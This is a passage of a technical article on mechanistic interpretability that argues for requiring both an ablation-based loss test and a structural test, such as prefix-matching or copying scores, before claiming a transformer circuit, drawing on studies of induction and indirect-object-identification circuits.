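# Requiring both a loss test and a structural test before claiming a circuit

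## What a circuit claim asserts and what a gate does

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out its internal computations. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The usual product is a circuit, which is a set of the network's components and their connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Claiming a circuit is easier than checking the claim, and a joint gate is one way to check it. Researchers write down two tests before looking at the data. One measures what the model loses when they disable the components, and the other checks whether the components have the internal form that the explanation describes.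 The researchers claim the circuit only if it passes both tests.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this literature are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward network, or MLP layer, adds. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one (the attention pattern), and writes a weighted mix of "values" from those positions into the stream.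 One pair of weight matrices determines the attention pattern and another determines what the head writes from each position, so researchers can examine the two separately. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model widely used in interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was one and about 0.69 nats if it was one half.

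### Ablation and patching

Since components only add to the stream, an experimenter can remove one component's contribution and leave the rest of the model running. This is called ablation. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero, with its mean, or with its value on another input, and sees what the model loses. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead used means computed over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names, which removes information about the names while keeping information about the grammar.

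Activation patching works with a pair of prompts, a clean one that the model answers correctly and a corrupted one that lacks the information it needs. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt but copies in one component's activation from the clean run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the resulting score for component $k$ as

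$$\Delta_F(k) = F(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})) - F(M(x_{\text{corr}}))$$

where $F$ is a measure of success, for instance the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A large score suggests that component $k$ carries what the corruption destroyed. It doesn't show that a collection of high-scoring components is a well-defined circuit, since some of them may be dispensable once the others are in place.

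### Two assertions in one claim

We can treat a model $M$ as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit $C$ is the subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues compute the circuit's output, $C(x)$, by ablating everything outside $C$ and reading the logits.

The induction circuit is the best-known example. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again later, the circuit predicts "urs". A previous-token head in an early layer writes, at the position of "urs", a record that "D" came just before. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "urs" and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences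 of random tokens. The head must show prefix matching (it attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one) and copying (it raises the logit of the token it attends to). The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to those positions.

Someone who says "these heads form an induction circuit" claims both that the model's skill at continuing repeated text depends on these heads and that the heads work by looking up the earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Ablation tests the dependence directly, but it gives much less evidence about the lookup, because removing a head does the same damage whatever the head was doing.

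A recent experiment shows the gap between finding that heads affect the loss and establishing what they compute. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, then scored the log-probability of the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on half the examples, picked the five whose removal lowered this score most, and measured their effects again on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the right word's probability by about a third. Huang still declines to say that these heads "compute induction" and places the result on the third rung of a five-rung ladder from correlation to mechanistic role.

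That restraint looks right. Three of the five heads are in layer 0, where an induction head would have no earlier head's output to read. Wang and colleagues had already listed head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6 among the five heads with the highest induction scores in the same model, and neither is on Huang's list. Some of Huang's heads may still contribute to induction. Wang and colleagues describe one of them, head 10 in layer 0, as attending rather fuzzily to earlier copies of the current token, and Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second induction mechanism in GPT-2 that starts from this kind of head. Finding out whether these heads contribute requires examining what they do, which more ablation scores of this kind would not show.

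### Null distributions, p-values and registration

To interpret a drop of 0.412 nats, one has to compare it with the effect of removing other heads. Huang therefore used matched controls, which are random sets of components of the same size as the candidate set that undergo the same intervention or measurement. Huang drew 1,000 sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 that matched the candidate set's number of heads in each layer but excluded the candidates. The spread of effects across such draws estimates the null distribution, the values a statistic takes when the claim is false. The draws from the whole model had a mean effect of 0.029 nats, and 90% of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113.

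The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null distribution is the right description. With $B$ random draws, of which $k$ match or beat the candidate, Huang estimates it as

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of the 1,000 draws matched the five heads, so $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001. With this formula, five control draws can't give a p-value below 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. A small p-value means that random sets rarely do this much damage. It isn't the probability that the claim is false, and it gives no information about mechanism.

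Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures, thresholds and decision rules before seeing the data they govern. In a small example from Huang's paper, the five heads hurt copying more than they hurt an unrelated arithmetic task, with $p = 0.078$, which is weakly suggestive at best. Huang had committed to a single larger rerun, which gave $p = 0.274$. Without that commitment, it would have been easy to stop at the first result or keep rerunning until a better one appeared. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) describes a stricter practice, in which researchers archive a machine-checkable criterion for every headline claim beforehand.

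### A gate and a score

A reported score leaves the reader to decide whether it is good enough. A gate sets a threshold for the score and specifies what can be claimed if the score meets it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four gates, called "bars", for a complete explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. One required the average divergence between the explanation's outputs and the model's to stay below $10^{-4}$. The measured divergence was 1.74 times that limit, so the explanation failed the gate, which McCann reports as a near-miss. Without the threshold, the same score would pass for a very good fit. The argument for gates is that a fixed threshold stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one that fits the result.

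McCann also acknowledges that an explanation passes the other three bars trivially when it comes from the same trained weights it is supposed to explain. It passes one by construction and the other two because the prediction is mathematically the same quantity as the measurement. Passing a gate therefore supports a claim only if the claim could have failed, which is worth checking before relying on the passes.

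### The running example

Suppose someone claims that the heads in a set $S$ are the induction heads of a model's induction circuit. Previous-token heads also belong to the circuit, but they would need a different score. We draw $B$ random sets $R_1, \dots, R_B$, each with the same number of heads from the same layers as $S$.

The loss criterion concerns repeated random sequences. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the rise in loss on the repeated part when the researcher ablates all of $S$ together, and compare it with the rise for each random set:

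$$p_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \Delta(R_b) \ge \Delta(S)\}}{B+1}$$

The structural criterion leaves the model intact. Let $m(S)$ be the mean prefix-matching score of the heads in $S$:

$$p_{\text{struct}} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : m(R_b) \ge m(S)\}}{B+1}$$

The joint gate passes only if both p-values are 0.05 or less. As an invented example, suppose that $B = 999$, and that 12 random sets raise the loss at least as much as $S$ does while 80 have prefix-matching scores at least as high. Then $p_{\text{loss}} = 0.013$ and $p_{\text{struct}} = 0.081$. The gate fails, so the researcher may not call $S$ an induction circuit, even though it passes the loss test.

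This description leaves several choices unstated. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) lists several that shape any circuit analysis, including which version of the extracted graph the researcher reports and which ablation or reference distribution defines "preserving the behaviour". How the researcher chose $S$ also matters. If they picked the heads for their high prefix-matching scores, $S$ is nearly certain to pass the structural criterion, which makes the criterion much like McCann's trivial bars. The criterion can be informative when $S$ was chosen another way, for example from a ranking of ablation effects like Huang's.

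### Where the design comes from

The joint gate combines older criteria and is not a settled standard or common practice. Lan and colleagues argue that the field has no standardized system for auditing its experiments. They point to two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods were not comparable.

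The loss test derives from Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads and judged the circuit by three criteria, all built from $F$, the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For the whole model, $F(M) = 3.56$.

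A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model on its own, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of $F(M)$, so the circuit is often said to recover 87% of the model's performance. But a faithful circuit can still leave out relevant heads. When the researchers ablated all the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying. A circuit without the backups would look about as faithful.

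Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same nodes are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. The circuit did well when $K$ was chosen at random or consisted of whole classes of heads. A greedy search for bad cases then found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, but it measures something different). Minimality tests for unnecessary nodes. For each node $v$, there should be some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is high. This difference was at least 1% of the original logit difference for every node, which is a low threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later set out similar idealized criteria.

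Wang and colleagues present the three criteria as ensuring "structural correspondence" between circuit and model. Under the joint gate, though, all three are loss criteria. Each compares logit differences after ablations, so a head that raised Mary's logit through a different mechanism would score the same. The study also has good evidence about mechanism, but that evidence is not part of the criteria and has no pass mark. For instance, the name movers gave the right name an average attention of 0.59, and their weights copied names in over 95% of samples, against under 20% for an average head. For the induction heads in the circuit, the researchers acknowledge skipping a fuller check of the weights for lack of time.

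Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, comes closer to requiring both tests. Xu screens for heads whose attention to the induction target is at least 50 times a uniform baseline, then ablates them as a group and compares the result with ablating random heads from the same layers. In every model tested, up to one with 7 billion total parameters, a group of three to six heads proved necessary for induction. (The studies by Xu, Huang and McCann are all single-author preprints on small models.) Xu uses the attention pattern to select the heads, so it cannot also serve as a test that rejects them. The 50-fold threshold was itself based on an ablation sweep on one of the models, where removing every head above it reduced performance to zero. In a later study of heads that tend to be active together, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) set an explicit rule for the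 verdict, with five random control sets and required directions for loss, accuracy and target logit. Under that rule, attention patterns can justify proposing a circuit, but only ablation decides the verdict, whereas the joint gate also rejects a circuit that fails the structural test.

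## The loss criterion and how it is measured

A circuit claim implies two predictions about the model's loss. If an experimenter removes the circuit and leaves the rest running, the loss should rise, because the circuit is necessary. If the experimenter removes everything else, the behaviour should survive, because the circuit is sufficient. Write $L$ for the intact model's average loss on the task and $L_{-C}$ for its loss after ablation of the circuit $C$. Necessity is the difference:

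$$N(C) = L_{-C} - L$$

The running example uses this quantity under the name $\Delta(S)$.

Sufficiency needs a scale, since a circuit running alone seldom matches the whole model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes any score $m$, such as a logit difference, and computes

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the intact model's average score, $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with everything ablated. A circuit that fully reproduces the model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty model scores 0. The paper's term for the opposite test is "completeness": removing the circuit should bring the score down to about $m(\emptyset)$. (Wang and colleagues use the same word for something else.)

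*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. The model scored 7.17 on ordinary addition and −1.26 on the off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit running, the off-by-one prompts scored 0.56, so the circuit recovered (7.17 − 0.56)/(7.17 + 1.26), or 78.4%, of the effect. The signs suggest that a positive score means the model prefers the ordinary sum. If so, the circuit alone still slightly preferred the ordinary sum, and fell just short of reproducing the off-by-one behaviour despite recovering 78.4% of the effect.

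Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If a model has two complete copies of a mechanism, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. A layer that every computation passes through is necessary for all of them but isn't sufficient for any. The running example deliberately tests only necessity, because $S$ leaves out the previous-token heads and so would fail a sufficiency test on its own even if the claim were true.

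### Which outcome to measure

Let $z_t$ be the logit of token $t$ and $y$ the right answer. The cross-entropy loss is

$$-z_y + \log \sum_t e^{z_t}$$

The target logit $z_y$ is easy to misread because adding the same amount to every logit changes it but leaves the probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged. A component that only shifts all the logits equally would look important if judged by $z_y$.

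The logit difference, $z_y - z_w$, between the right answer $y$ and a particular wrong answer $w$ is unaffected by shifts that add the same amount to both logits. It equals the log of the odds between the two tokens, so GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on indirect object identification (IOI) corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But this measure covers only two tokens, so an ablation that moved probability from both names to the word "the" could greatly raise the loss without changing the logit difference.

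Accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked token changes. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on simple addition and 99.5% on the copying task. Ablation cannot lower an accuracy of zero, and a model near 100% can lose much of its confidence without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 nats on addition and −0.83 on copying, so it could still rise or fall on both tasks.

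An accuracy floor is especially misleading when someone wants to show that a circuit matters for one task and not another. Suppose a tester reports that ablating some heads lowers copying accuracy and leaves arithmetic accuracy unchanged. Because arithmetic accuracy is already 0.0% and cannot fall, any heads whose ablation lowers copying accuracy would pass this test.

Researchers can also choose whether to compare the ablated model with the correct answers or with the original model. Li and Janson (2024) compare it with the original model in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities. The choice matters because some heads make the correct answer less likely, and removing one lowers the loss but raises the divergence. The loss on correct answers seems better for testing the claim that certain heads produce a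 behaviour, while divergence suits the claim that a circuit reproduces the model.

### What replaces the missing activation

The replacement can be zero, the mean, or the component's value on another input. Resampling picks that input at random, while counterfactual ablation uses a closely matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value itself causes, either because later components process the input as if it were a different one or because the value conflicts with everything else they receive. A measure of the component's importance should include only the deletion effect.

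To get closer to it, they search for the constant $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, each at least as harmful as $a^*$. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resampling ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

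On IOI in GPT-2 small, zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all did much more damage to a typical component than ablation with the best constant. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as the best constant did.

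The gate depends only on how $S$ ranks among random sets, so its result would not change if an ablation inflated every effect by the same factor. But the choice of ablation also changes how components rank. Importance scores from zero ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.590 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the best constant.

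Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to see why zero can be such a strange choice. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner, then setting the neuron to $v$ amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\bar{a} - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 is the untouched model, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. For a hypothetical neuron with $a = 4$ and $a' = 2$, setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0, as a tester would want. Setting it to zero, known as zero ablation, gives a dose of −3, well past its value for the opposite answer. Zero ablation also gives a different dose on every prompt.

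Sufficiency scores also depend on how they are measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit's faithfulness changes with whether the experimenter ablates nodes or edges, is lower under resampling than under mean ablation, and rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues average the logit differences over all prompts before taking a percentage, so prompts where the circuit overshoots can cancel prompts where it falls short.

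Large effects often survive these choices. In the off-by-one study, zero, mean and prompt-specific ablation of the key heads all reduced off-by-one accuracy to 0%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. The risk is greatest for results near a gate's threshold, where the choice of ablation can change a pass to a fail. For the induction example, a sensible choice would be to take replacement values from random sequences with no repeat, which removes the earlier occurrence while keeping the positions and the kind of token.

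### Removing the wrong thing

An ablation can also miss its target altogether. In GPT-2, the attention block joins the outputs $z_1, \dots, z_H$ of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. This is the same as adding up a separate contribution from each head:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

To remove head $h$, the experimenter must set $z_h$ to zero before multiplication by the output matrix. An easy mistake is to zero the $h$-th slice of the block's output instead. The matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so this deletes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of head $h$'s in place.

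Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty and correct versions on the copying task. Their scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The scores were also almost uncorrelated in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. The faulty code runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking. Matched controls might not expose the mistake, because they would go through the same faulty step, and the most damaging slices could still do more damage than random ones. Huang's remedy is a set of automated checks that the intervention zeroes the intended head's values and leaves every other head's unchanged. A tester can run these checks before collecting any results.

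### Testing circuits against a null hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) defines five statistical tests for a good circuit, three of which describe an ideal circuit.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each input. If the two are interchangeable, each should do better about half the time. With $\Delta$ as the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

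$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails as clearly as a useless one.

The independence test compares the intact model's scores with its scores after the experimenter removes the circuit. If the circuit was solely responsible for the model's performance, the two scores on each input should be unrelated. Shi and colleagues measured the relation with a statistic that also detects nonlinear dependence, then compared the result with values from shuffled data.

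The minimality test checks for useless edges. The researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this many times to get a null distribution for edges that presumably do nothing. The circuit fails if removing any one of its own edges changes the score too little compared with this distribution, after a correction for testing many edges.

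The two flexible tests compare the candidate circuit with random circuits. For sufficiency, the candidate must be more faithful to the model than at least a fraction $q^*$ of random circuits. For partial necessity, removing the candidate must do more damage than removing at least a fraction $q^*$ of them. The paper used $q^* = 0.9$, 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05. With these settings, the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits to pass the binomial test.

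The researchers tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, from small programs compiled directly into transformer weights, so the true circuit was known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of "x" tokens. The other four came from earlier research on trained models. They include the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

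| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity, against random circuits outside the candidate | Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | 2-layer, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
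| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 4-layer, attention only | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results report that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but an appendix states that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring edges could be distinguished from the useless ones.

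None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The induction circuit beat the full model on 3% of inputs, greater-than on 7%, docstring on 10% and IOI on 24%. Several were also larger than necessary. The researchers could remove about half the edges from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

In tests of sufficiency, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as the whole model. The 90% result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random circuit performs badly if it lacks even a few crucial edges, and it nearly always lacks some. If a random circuit included each edge independently with 90% probability, it would contain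 all of 100 particular edges about 3 times in 100,000.

The choice of ablation can change the outcome of a necessity test. For IOI and greater-than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the candidate circuit when the replacement values came from a matched prompt with different key words. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Li and Janson's idea of spoofing may explain this. If every activation comes from the other prompt, the activations are at least consistent with each other, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes information from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

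A pass is also stronger evidence in some of these tests than in others. In all three ideal tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the data fail to show otherwise, which is more likely with a small or noisy dataset. The induction circuit passed independence with $p = 0.669$ on 40 text sequences, and the researchers did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. In the partial necessity test, a circuit passes only if the data reject the null hypothesis that it is ordinary. A gate should also require this kind of rejection, as the running example does.

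Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a weak test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100 of its controls. Because every circuit passed, the test can't help researchers choose between competing circuits.

### Necessary for this task, or for any task

Li and Subramani looked at whether circuits that pass a necessity test have anything to do with the task in question. They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, an automated method scored every component on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then measured

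$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

where the control is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. With one automated method, circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average necessity of 0.56, so they easily beat their controls.

The next step was to remove the circuits for other tasks. Let $D_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablation of task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for $A$ is its own circuit's drop minus the average drop from the other circuits:

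$$G_A = D_A^A - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{B \neq A} D_A^B$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks. For those same circuits the average gap was 0.7 percentage points. Removing the circuit for science questions, say, hurt addition about as much as removing the addition circuit did. A second automated method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had much larger gaps, 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied so much from one example to the next that the task's circuit covered a median of only about 4% of the neurons chosen for any single example.

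The circuits probably lack specificity because they overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. It isn't clear how far this applies to small sets of attention heads found by careful manual analysis. The two automated methods also disagreed a good deal about which components belonged to a given task, so some of the lack of specificity may come from the methods. The result still shows a weakness in the usual comparison with random sets. Those sets consist mostly of unimportant components, so a set of generally important ones will beat them on almost any task.

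Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, reports more encouraging results for models given extra training to concentrate a behaviour into few connections. Removing the IOI circuit cut median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. For behaviours that the training did not target, the same search found circuits of about the same size before and after training. But these circuits come from modified models, so they are weak evidence of how specific an ordinary model's circuits are.

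A tester can add specificity to the loss criterion by requiring more damage to the target task than to an unrelated one, by a larger margin than random sets of heads produce. Huang tested this by comparing copying with addition. For the heads selected in GPT-2 small, the damage to copying was 0.139 nats greater than the damage to addition, but 90% of the random sets gave differences between −0.130 and 0.163. In the larger rerun the difference shrank to 0.056 nats. The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass the specificity test, with $p = 0.001$. So GPT-2 small's heads have a solid effect on copying and would have passed a loss criterion with only random-head controls, but there is no reliable evidence that the effect is specific to copying.

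### Redundancy and self-repair

A real circuit can fail a necessity test when the model has redundant components. For example, if two heads each supply the right answer and the output needs only one, removing either head alone changes nothing. Removing both destroys the behaviour, but tests that remove one component at a time will miss both heads.

Senthil Kumar checked how common such dependencies are. In ordinary circuits matched for accuracy, the median share of edges whose individual removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 points was 0%. All 48 condensed circuits in the pairwise test contained at least one pair of edges whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. This is a good reason to ablate all of $S$ together, as the running example does.

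Joint ablation of $S$ doesn't help if the spare lies outside $S$. The standard case is the IOI circuit, which has backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these backups matter. Removing the three main name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A strict loss threshold could therefore reject the main name movers, even though they are among the best-understood heads in any language model.

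The usual name for such compensation is self-repair. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set $S$. Their score for a head $u$ is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when the experimenter ablates $u$. A dormant backup has a small effect at first and a large one afterwards. An irrelevant head has a small effect both times, and no measurement of single heads in the intact model can be relied on to separate the two.

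The score ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because earlier researchers had identified these backups in a similar way, by observing which heads changed after an ablation.

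Ahmad and colleagues dispute the picture of spare parts switching on. They argue that the compensating components are already at work in the intact model, pushing against the main signal, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. In their account, a component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line in the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, a hypothetical component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the main signal is gone. The measured damage is therefore 3 units too small, even though nothing has switched on.

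They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. They had chosen these components for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This fits their account but doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

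A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a plain ablation understates what the main heads do either way. One remedy is to hold the later components at their intact-run values while removing $S$, so that they cannot adjust. When Gong and colleagues froze the recovered backups this way, the IOI logit difference fell sharply. The result measures what $S$ contributes rather than what the model would lose in practice. The random sets need the same freezing for the comparison to be fair.

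The other remedy is to include the backups in the claim. The tester then ablates the main heads and the backups together and compares the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same combined size. The claim changes from "these three heads are necessary" to "these eleven heads are jointly necessary". This also lets the tester cheat, perhaps unintentionally. A search for the heads whose removal hurts most after $S$ is gone will always find some, and adding them to a set that has just failed will make the damage look larger. The search should therefore use separate data, and the tester should decide whether backups count before running the test that the gate depends on.

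## The structural criterion and how it is measured

The structural criterion is meant to test how the components work, which the loss criterion leaves open. Structure can be measured in several ways, and the same heads can score high on one measure and low on another. For an induction circuit, the researcher could measure where the heads attend, what their weights do with the tokens they attend to, or whether they read the output of an earlier head. Other explanations predict that a weight matrix is sparse in a particular basis, or that an extracted graph contains certain edges.

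### Where a head attends

The prefix-matching score comes from a simple experiment. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) give a model the same random sequence of $n = 50$ tokens twice in a row. The score of head $h$ is

$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_h(i,\, i-n+1)$$

where $\alpha_h(i, j)$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The token at position 60 repeats the one at position 10, for example, so an induction head should attend to position 11. The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head might find the right position just by attending to words that would plausibly come next.

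At position $i$, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each available position a weight of $1/i$, so its average score is about 0.014 for $n = 50$ and 0.027 for $n = 25$. A threshold set as a multiple of this baseline therefore depends on sequence length. Xu's 50-fold screen would require a score of 0.69 for $n = 50$ but 1.37 for $n = 25$, which is impossible because attention scores cannot exceed 1.

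The number of repeats can also affect the score. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated four times, so a token in the last copy has three correct positions to attend to. A perfect head scores 1 if the researcher sums its attention to all the correct positions, but about 0.5 if the researcher averages over them. A gate's threshold is therefore meaningful only when the scoring method is specified.

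The attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes, so it doesn't test the copying half of the definition. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right position but lower the logit of the token there. A set of such heads could pass the structural criterion of the running example while working against induction.

That criterion also averages over the heads in $S$, so two heads scoring 0.9 can offset a third that scores zero. The claim is that every head in $S$ is an induction head, so the lowest score would test it better than the mean.

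### What a head copies

To test copying, a researcher can look directly at the weights. A head's value matrix $W_V$ reads from the residual stream and its output matrix $W_O$ writes back to it. Adding the embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token:

$$C_h = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the amount that the head adds to the logit of $t$ when it attends fully to $s$. A head that copies should have large positive entries on the diagonal, where $t = s$. A common summary uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table:

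$$\text{copying}(h) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and close to zero for a large random matrix. Olsson and colleagues found that, in small attention-only models, this result correlates well with a copying score based on what heads do on random tokens.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, though. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens and the table

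$$C_h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the head gets a perfect copying score. But when it attends to the second token, it raises that token's logit by 1 and the first token's by 5. Checking how often the attended token gets the largest boost would expose the problem. Wang and colleagues used a test of this type on the name movers. It covers only names, which is all their claim requires.

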